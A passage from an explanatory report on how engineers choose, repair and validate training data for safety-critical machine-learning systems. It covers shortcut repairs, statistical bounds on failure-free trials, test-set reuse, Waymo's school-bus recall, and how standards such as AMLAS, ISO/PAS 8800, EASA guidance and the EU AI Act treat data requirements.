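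Their remedy trains a separate final layer for each known clue and another layer that decides how much weight to give each. On UrbanCars, it kept accuracy at 96.7% and reduced the drop in accuracy when both clues mislead to 5.9 points. It works only for clues that engineers can name. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can push a model towards unknown ones, and that the usual tests check only for the known ones.

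Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simplified model in which every clue counts for or against the right answer by a fixed amount. If s is the strength of the real feature, such as the shape of the car, the model is right when

s + (strengths of the clues that help) − (strengths of the clues that mislead) > 0.

A successful repair removes a clue from the sum. Suppose the car's shape has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. The table gives the total for each kind of image, and a negative total means a wrong answer.

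| Image | No repair | Background repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues help | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the object misleads | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Before the repair, a helpful background offset the misleading object, so the model classified those images correctly. Afterwards, the shape alone could not outweigh the object, and the model began to get those images wrong. The worst total still rose, from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model the worst total never falls as engineers repair more clues, although the totals for particular groups can. Engineers can stop once the real feature outweighs all the remaining clues together.

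Experiments with real networks mostly agreed. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes, added a watermark as a second clue, and repaired a clue by randomizing it in the training images. Repairing the background raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Repairing both clues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The side effect was far larger for small pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial clues, where repairing four clues lowered accuracy by 42 points on images in which only some of the other four were misleading.

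Mistakes in the repair data also lowered accuracy. When Alavi swapped the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the altered pictures and kept the old labels, accuracy in the worst group fell from the 93.4% reached after the background repair to 63.4%. Teams that produce training images with a generator should check a sample by eye. The work is a preprint by a single author who used AI tools for much of it, including drafts of the proofs, so it needs independent confirmation.

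### How many clean trials are enough

If the retrained detector makes no mistake on 100 new rainy-night images, its true error rate could still be well above zero. With an error rate of p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can ask how large p could be before a clean run became a surprise, say with a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

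| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. If they collect test images in ordinary driving, where one image in ten shows a rainy night, they need about 30,000 images to get 3,000 of rainy nights.

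The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand frames from 30 drives are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, since all the frames of one drive show the same street, the same rain and often the same pedestrian. Thirty drives without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% per drive. Testing 3,000 images from a simulator without a failure puts a bound on the failure rate in that simulator, but not on the road.

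Many requirements allow some errors, and this detector may get up to 15% of rainy-night images wrong. To show by the same 95% standard that its error rate is below 15%, the engineers could accept at most 8 errors in 100 images, or about 130 in 1,000. A result of 15 errors in 100 would not show that the detector meets the requirement, since its true error rate could easily be 20%.

Checking whether retraining made the detector worse elsewhere takes a different comparison. If the error on fine days rises from 2% to 3%, a test on 1,000 images will show about 30 errors instead of 20, but two separate samples could easily differ that much by chance. The engineers learn more if they run the old and new detectors on the same images and count the answers that changed. Suppose 12 images went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If retraining had made no real difference, a split at least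 this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. If 45 had got worse and 35 better, the net loss would again be 10 images, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. Some changes are normal. D'Amour and colleagues found that two equally accurate copies of a network can disagree on 16% of ordinary test pictures.

### Test sets that wear out

Engineers who move failed test images into the training data need new test images, since the old ones can no longer show how the detector handles unfamiliar scenes. Even if the model never trains on a test set, the set becomes less reliable when engineers repeatedly use it to choose between versions. Suppose they have 1,000 rainy-night test images and train 20 versions of the detector, each with a true error of 20%. The measured errors will vary by chance, and if they vary independently, the lowest will be about 17.6%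 on average. A team that keeps that version will believe it has made progress, but a new set of images will probably show an error of about 20%.

The illusion can grow much larger when each attempt uses earlier scores. Suppose someone labels the 1,000 test images "pedestrian" or "vehicle" at random without looking at them, submits the list, and learns only its score. If fewer than half the labels are right, they reverse them all. After 101 such lists, they take the majority label for each image. The combined list will be right on about 60% of the test images, or about 79% with 1,001 lists. On new images it would be right half the time. For k lists and n images, the false gain grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n) when k is much smaller than n.

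Testing many models does far less harm if the engineers choose them all before they see any result. The classical limit on the gap between training error and true error then also applies to the gap between test error and true error, with the number of models in place of the number of rules. For 1,000 test images and δ = 5%, the limit is 6.4 percentage points for 100 models and 8.0 points for 10,000. Engineers repairing a weak point cannot choose all their models in advance, because they choose each new data set after looking at the last failures.

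Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed a way to reuse test data safely. Engineers can access the test set only through a program, which compares each model's training result with its test result. If the two are close, the program reports only the training result, and if they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the test result with a little random noise. The engineers find out when they have fitted the model too closely to its training data, but learn little about particular test images, so the same set can be used for many more rounds.

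The method works better as a final check than as a way to make repairs. To learn why the detector fails on rainy nights, an engineer has to look at the images, and the program is meant to prevent that. Each report above the threshold also uses up part of a limited allowance, and a large network with almost no training error would exceed the threshold nearly every time.

In practice, reusing test sets has done less harm than the theory predicts. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models to the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even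 larger margin. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test images, later improvements should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

This is less reassuring when engineers are repairing a weak point. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, and researchers mostly compared overall scores on it. A rainy-night slice may have only 100 images, and the engineers study each failure before they choose new data. They would be wise to hold back a batch of rainy-night images that nobody inspects, test the finished detector on it once, and collect another batch for the next release.

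### Waymo and the school buses

Public use tests a repair more severely than a laboratory can. Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates driverless taxis in American cities. In September 2025, some of them began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, though every US state requires drivers to wait. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October.

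NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes how the fault arose. The cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. The change exposed a fault in features that had not caused this problem before. Kuwajima and colleagues warn of such effects when they write that changing anything changes everything.

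Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall on 10 December. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the broadcaster KSAT that the updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025).

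In a letter of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused, and that by 1 December the company had received its 20th citation, after saying it had fixed the problem (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

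Waymo also held a data-collection session with the district, which Wired covered, but violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The second involved a bus on a special-needs route. In one January incident, a remote worker assisting the car wrongly answered "No". More pictures of school buses in the training data would not have corrected that answer, though a car that recognised the situation with more certainty might not have needed help.

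Public documents do not show whether added data failed here. Waymo's recall report describes a software update that stops the system from treating an obstruction as more important than waiting for the bus, and other improvements around school buses. It does not mention training data or retraining. Waymo may have changed a hand-written rule, retrained a model or done both, and public documents do not show how it used the data from Austin.

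On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after 17 November 2025, and it wants to find out what caused them. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had "made significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

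The later incidents show that the fix did not close the weak point, but it may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer. If that period included eight months of school, and driving and reporting stayed the same, a fix that prevented three quarters of the violations would still leave as many after it as before. If the cars drove more after the fix, or people watched them more closely, most of the known incidents could have come after it even if it prevented more than three quarters of the violations.

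Waymo's reply also has limits. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, so violations can still occur in a period without citations, and cars meet fewer school buses in summer, when schools close. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports two million miles driven a week, but distance is a poor substitute for citations because most of those miles involve no school bus. A better measure would be how often Waymo's cars have met a stopped school bus since the fix, and how often they failed to wait. About 3,000 independent encounters without a failure would support a claim that the cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters.

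## Whether an accepted procedure exists

In 2019 Kuwajima and colleagues wrote that they knew of no standard or widely accepted process for designing training data. Since then, universities, standards bodies and regulators have published guides and drafted rules, and the European Union has passed a law that covers training data. How much this changes the situation depends on what a procedure would have to specify.

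For the pedestrian detector, a complete procedure would settle five questions:

- Which conditions must the data cover?
- How many examples does each condition need?
- How should engineers search for weak points?
- What data should they add when they find one?
- When may they stop?

One way to judge a procedure is to imagine two teams following it separately. If both would collect similar data sets and stop at about the same point, the procedure settles what to collect and when to stop. If one team could photograph 500 rainy nights and the other 50,000 while both followed every step, the procedure leaves the most important decisions to the teams.

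A procedure could be called "accepted" because it has been published, because a regulator or customer requires it, or because it has been shown to work. It can meet any one of these tests without meeting the others. Anyone can publish a procedure, but showing that it works takes evidence that teams using it build models with fewer dangerous failures than teams that don't.

### What engineers report

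For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each about how they specify data for safety-critical systems. Eight came from five companies, including a carmaker and a global telecommunication network supplier, and two were academic researchers who had worked in industry.

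Four of the ten interviewees reported a lack of guidelines or processes for selecting training data. Selection often followed what the study calls "grown habits", which nobody had properly documented. Six said their requirements did not specify how varied the data should be or when a data set was complete. One interviewee's team had a requirement that images contain a road, but it did not specify what kind. Another team had to collect data in varying weather, and the developer asked the interviewers, "What does that mean?" A third interviewee wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. The detector's table of driving conditions and their shares would answer that question, but someone has to produce the table.

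Three people blamed an unclear operational design domain. In some cases, engineers fitted the domain, meaning the conditions of use, to whatever data was available.

Half of the interviewees found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. One said the vehicle standard ISO 26262 helps hardware designers work out how many faults per hour are acceptable but gives no failure rates for software. A requirements engineer added that the standard does not cover whether data are representative.

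Ten interviews with people suggested by contacts at the companies cannot show how common these problems are. The questions were open, so the six people who did not mention missing guidelines may have lacked them too. The study also predates the main road-vehicle document on AI safety, which came out in December 2024. But the interviewees included experienced people at very large companies, who would be unlikely to overlook a widely accepted procedure.

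More recent work offers better ways to write data requirements, but little evidence about whether practice has changed. In 2026, Alenezi still calls requirements engineering the least studied phase of developing such systems. He proposes that teams specify the sources, volume, freshness and quality thresholds of their data as testable obligations, and audit the available data before committing to a plan. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) draws on an existing template in which each data requirement has an identifier, a type (collection, representativeness, preparation or annotation), links to related requirements and a list of evidence to gather from early exploration of the data. An engineer could use such a template to record that 10% of images must show rainy nights, but would still have to find out whether 10% is the right figure.

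### A worked example for road signs

AMLAS, the guide by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, covers the work from a whole system's safety requirements to the release of a learned component. Its data stage uses the criteria of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) applies the same criteria to a pedestrian detector. Its requirements call for a "sufficient" range of surroundings, pedestrians and partly hidden figures, but do not give a number. Borg and colleagues then followed AMLAS for SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system, and published all the resulting documents. Their project shows that a team can carry out the method, but not that the method produces a safer detector, because no second team worked without AMLAS for comparison.

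Some of these ideas have since reached the car industry's own standards work. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as ISO/PAS 8800. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Its chapter on data runs to about 15 pages and has a section headed "Dataset design". That section covers the activity that Kuwajima and colleagues found missing, but takes up only about one page, compared with about six for analysing data sets for safety problems.

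Richard Hawkins, the first author of AMLAS, wrote a guide to the new document for the British Standards Institution, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It lists the document's main obligations. A team must define a life cycle for its data sets and allow for changes when the safety requirements change or problems appear in use. It must look for shortcomings in the data that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, identify their causes and specify countermeasures. It must also be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement.

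His example is a component that finds traffic signs in camera images. The analysis starts from how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this and similar considerations, Hawkins derives the requirement that the component detect and correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. He then translates the safety requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. The component has to reach this score throughout a stated range of conditions:

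| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Five examples of data requirements follow. The images should be sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera, and every sign in them should be one found on British roads. Each labelled box should contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Each sign in the British regulations should have the same number of images. The data should represent every viable combination of the features in the table.

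An outsider could check the three requirements about British signs, labelled boxes and equal numbers without asking the team what it meant. Checking the other two depends on how the team interprets "sufficiently" and "viable".

Requiring every combination is also very demanding. The table allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728, combinations. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, and Hawkins wants the relevant features present for all kinds. That makes 74,304 cases, more than the number of images. Even if half of the cases were impossible, the team would have an average of fewer than two images for each remaining case. Covering every pair of values would be more realistic, because the six features have only 183 pairs of values and the data contain an average of about 1,200 images per sign.

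Hawkins also describes how the team checks the data against the requirements and the compromises it makes. The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not apply in Britain, but the data still lacks British signs that are not used on German roads. The images also come from a different camera, which the team accepts because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. Warning signs for particular wild animals are too rare, so the team merges them into one class. Speed-limit signs are plentiful, so it uses only some of them. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic samples, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. It then inspects a random sample of the generated images.

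Each decision may be reasonable, and a written record lets a reviewer challenge it. For example, a reviewer might object that training on artificial rain may not prepare a detector for real rain, as the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues suggest. The requirements would not settle the dispute, because they do not limit how much of the rain may be artificial.

The team trains many candidate models, keeps those that meet the requirements on internal test data and chooses the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. People outside the development team assemble the verification data, adding extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model scores above 0.90 until simulated haze reaches half its maximum level. This gives the team a clear stopping point, but the threshold comes from its own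 safety analysis, and another team could justify a different one.

### What "balanced" data means

Several of these documents call for balanced data, but the term doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. In Hawkins, it means equal numbers of examples for each kind of sign. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), it means data with the same statistics as the conditions of use. The latter paper criticises the usual completeness checks, which rely on an ontology, a structured list of the things in a domain and their properties. An ontology for driving may contain rain, night and umbrellas without showing how often they occur together.

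The paper proposes adding probabilities to the ontology. Engineers can compare their training data with this model of the domain and find, for example, that rainy nights make up 3% of the images but 10% of driving. They can also draw random descriptions from the model, such as "rain, night, adult with umbrella", and produce an image for each. The paper compares this with the careful work done to obtain a representative sample for Germany's official household survey. Engineers could use the method to answer the interviewee's question about how much of the data should show darkness, if someone has measured how often people drive in the dark.

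In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, the National Academies recommend a different procedure. Engineers first divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios. They collect some data for each scenario and draw a learning curve. They then set an accuracy target, stricter where a mistake would do more harm, and use the curve to estimate how much data they need to reach it. The training data therefore need not have the same mix of scenarios as ordinary driving.

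The invented figures for the pedestrian detector show how much the choice matters. Suppose the engineers are limited to 10,000 images, and the error in each condition follows the learning curves assumed earlier, with exponents of 0.5 for fine days, 0.3 for rainy nights and 0.4 for the other two conditions.

| Condition | Images in proportion to driving | Test error | Images in equal shares | Test error |
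|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 4,000 | 2.0% | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| Fine night | 3,000 | 4.0% | 2,500 | 4.3% |
| Rainy day | 2,000 | 5.0% | 2,500 | 4.6% |
| Rainy night | 1,000 | 30.0% | 2,500 | 22.8% |
| Overall, weighted by driving | 10,000 | 6.0% | 10,000 | 5.5% |

Equal shares happen to give a lower overall error here, but neither data set meets the requirement of at most 15% error on rainy nights. An engineer using the National Academies' approach would start from that requirement and find that meeting it takes about 10,000 images of rainy nights alone. The team would then have to find the money, weaken the requirement or exclude rainy nights from the detector's operating conditions. It is useful to make this decision early, and a team following a rule about proportions would not have known it was needed.

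Representative data are still the right choice for estimating how often the detector will fail in use. Hawkins similarly warns against balancing verification data the way he balances development data.

### Aviation rules in draft

Aircraft makers already have detailed rules for ordinary software in DO-178C. In 2019, the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI. One reason for a new standard, according to the committee's slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), is that nobody can directly trace the detailed design of a trained model to the functions it should perform.

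The proposed standard covers the development of learned components for aircraft and air traffic control, including requirements for data quality. Its first edition is deliberately limited to models trained on labelled examples before use that do not keep learning in operation. In aircraft, it also excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A second edition should add other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

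Agreement on the standard has been slow. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases, which would show engineers how to apply the standard, have been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so companies may have the standard for six months before they have official examples.

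The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules in response to the EU's AI Act. It published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet published its responses as of September 2026, and a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In an account of its framework prepared for a meeting of civil aviation authorities, EASA says a developer needs evidence that the system works safely within its declared operating conditions, and controls on how people collect, select and label data and ensure that the data are representative.

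EASA has also published guidance papers that give developers an idea of what the agency will look for. The 283-page second edition of its concept paper includes a section on "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence about how a team prepared its data and trained the model. In June 2026, EASA put a third edition out for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that can work without a person present.

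In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, staff at CAE, a company that makes flight simulators and trains pilots, describe the proposed rules as high-level and independent of any particular technology. The same rules can therefore cover a cockpit assistant and an air traffic control tool, but they are unlikely to specify how many training images an engineer needs.

### European law and data-quality standards

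The AI Act gives some data requirements legal force. For high-risk systems trained on data, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers have to consider the setting in which people will use the system, identify gaps in the data and work out how to deal with them. They also have to look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs (as quoted in slides by EASA).

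These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act applies indirectly to cars and aircraft, because EU lawmakers and agencies must take its requirements into account when they write rules for those products, as in EASA's proposal. A carmaker building the pedestrian detector would therefore mainly follow vehicle rules and would not have to comply with Article 10 directly.

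The EU usually relies on technical standards to turn a legal requirement such as "sufficiently representative" into a test. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, explains how existing and planned standards and laws on data relate to one another. As a technical report, it does not set requirements or create a presumption of compliance.

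Among international standards, the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning comes closest to the subject. It defines measures for properties such as completeness, balance and representativeness, and describes how an organisation can manage data quality. The interviewee who asked Heyn and colleagues for a good measure of variety would find candidates in it, but users have to choose a threshold for each measure in each project. The series also concerns the quality of data more than the behaviour of a trained model, so a detector can fail on rainy nights even if its training data scores well on every measure.

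Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) began publishing its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in 2020. A team following it first divides the task into cases by combining attributes such as weather and time of day. It then checks whether each important case has enough data and whether the dataset as a whole has the same mix of cases as the conditions of use. The guideline treats these as two qualities that can conflict, so a team with a limited budget has to decide which matters more. The table of 10,000 images shows the same conflict, and the guideline is right to state it explicitly instead of just calling for "balanced" data.

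### The documents against the five questions

The table compares what each document offers an engineer. It leaves out the SAE and EUROCAE standard, whose text could still change before publication.

| Document | Conditions to cover | Examples per condition | Search for weak points | Data to add | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Team derives them from the operating conditions | "Sufficient", no figure | Tests against safety requirements, on separate data | Team decides | When the model meets the team's safety requirements |
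| ISO/PAS 8800, as applied by Hawkins | Stated features and their combinations | Equal numbers per sign, no total | Safety analysis of the data, then tests in extreme conditions | Countermeasures that the team chooses | When the model reaches a score that the team has justified |
| National Academies | Catalogue of scenarios | Estimate from a learning curve | Error in each scenario, tests for misleading clues | More data where accuracy is too low, and data on new kinds of object | When every scenario meets its target |
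| EASA's framework | Declared operating conditions | Representative, no figure | Robustness tests and monitoring in use | Developer decides | When the evidence shows safe performance |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Intended purpose and setting | Sufficiently representative, no figure | Examination for bias and gaps | Developer decides how to close gaps | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | User decides | Measures, no general threshold | Mostly faults in the data | User decides | When the data meet the user's thresholds |
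| AIST guideline | Combinations of attributes that the team selects | Enough for each case, no general figure | Tests of the trained model | Team decides | Depends on the level of quality required |

The documents agree most on how to choose conditions. The method is to start from where and how people will use the system, list what varies there, and check the data against the list. Carmakers have more guidance than they did in 2019, because ISO 34503 gives them a common structure for describing these conditions. Hawkins uses that structure in his example.

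The guidance on how many examples to collect is much weaker. Only the National Academies describe a way to calculate the number, and they add that engineers need new tools to specify data this way. Banks and Ashmore's 2019 list of nine areas for checking data includes sufficiency but no formula for it.

Guidance is weakest on what to add after a failure, even though Kuwajima and colleagues pointed to this gap when they criticised the rule about training and test error. A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 has to find the cause of a shortcoming and specify a countermeasure, but it must decide for itself whether the detector needs new photographs, generated rain, better labels or another camera.

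Most of the documents tie the decision to stop to a requirement the team set in advance. This is better than stopping when the money runs out or the average error looks low. It also requires enough test data, since supporting a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

### Language-model laboratories

Developers of language models face the same five questions on a much larger scale. Alenezi reports that teams building systems around these models increasingly write their requirements as tests, which they keep under version control and rerun throughout the system's life. The tests help teams decide when to stop, but choosing the training data remains a separate problem.

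Laboratories often publish what they did for one particular model, as the developers of ZGCM-1 did with their search for a data mixture. *Tülu 3* (2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is among the most complete public accounts. It describes how the institute further trained existing language models, and comes with the data, code and tests so that others can repeat or adapt the work. These accounts describe what worked for certain models, but not what evidence another team would need before it could call its own data adequate. AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 are meant to specify such evidence. No large commercial laboratory seems to have published a general procedure of that kind for its training data.

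*AutoTrainess*, by Yu and colleagues, comes closer in one respect, because the researchers tested their software agent with and without its written procedure, a comparison that the safety documents lack. The procedure brought a modest gain, and not all of it came from the steps on data.

### How much a standard can fix

People who expect a general procedure to emerge can point to how similar the documents have become. Car and aircraft engineers now start from operating conditions, derive data requirements, keep verification data separate and return to the data when a test fails. The National Academies add that learning curves often follow regular patterns that engineers can use in different fields. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* goes further and suggests that engineers may one day be able to generate a complete, balanced training set from a model of the conditions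 of use.

Some of this agreement is between documents that share an author. Hawkins is the first author of AMLAS, a co-author of the study on pedestrian crossings and the author of the guide to ISO/PAS 8800, and he also sits on the British committee that follows the international work on vehicle standards. His work on all three documents may have helped spread good practice, but their use of the same four criteria does not count as three separate confirmations.

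In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO argues against a detailed procedure. It considers detailed requirements on the process or the product "not possible" because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. The document instead focuses on principles that help each project build its own argument that the system is safe. On a strict version of this view, a standard can require engineers to record where their data came from, why they chose it and how they tested the result, but should leave the choice of data to people who know the task.

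Experiments on data support part of this argument. The most harmful training examples differed between language models, and questions written to fool a model helped in one study but not in another. Tae and Whang's program Slice Tuner acquired very uneven numbers of pictures for different classes of clothes, numbers that nobody could have looked up in a standard.

Yet Slice Tuner is itself a general procedure, even though the numbers it produces depend on the task. The argument that every task is different is a good reason not to write "10,000 rainy-night images" into a standard, but a poor reason to leave out a method for working out the number. A standard could require a team to state an error limit for every named condition, justify the amount of data with a learning curve, test each repair on images that played no part in it, and compare the old and new models on the same inputs. These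 requirements go beyond record-keeping and would apply whether the model detects pedestrians or tumours.

Ordinary engineering standards also leave design choices open. An engineer can follow DO-178C fully and still choose among many algorithms. Reviewers can check the chosen design before the software runs, but they have no agreed way to do the same for training data.

The choice of conditions will be the hardest part to standardise. The National Academies warn that the safety of a learned component rests on the assumption that its training data cover every important way new situations could vary, and that engineers can't check this before the system is in use. They suggest having several teams write the requirements independently. If one team lists wheelchairs and another does not, engineers can find the gap before an accident reveals it. Agreement between the teams is a good sign, but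 it doesn't prove the requirements are complete, because every team may have overlooked the same thing.

A similar experiment could test the procedures themselves. Researchers could give several teams the same task and budget, have half of them follow AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800, and measure each finished model's errors, condition by condition, on data that no team had seen. This would be expensive because every team would have to build a complete data set. Yu and colleagues could run their comparison because their "engineer" was a program. There seems to be no published trial of this kind with human teams building safety-critical systems.
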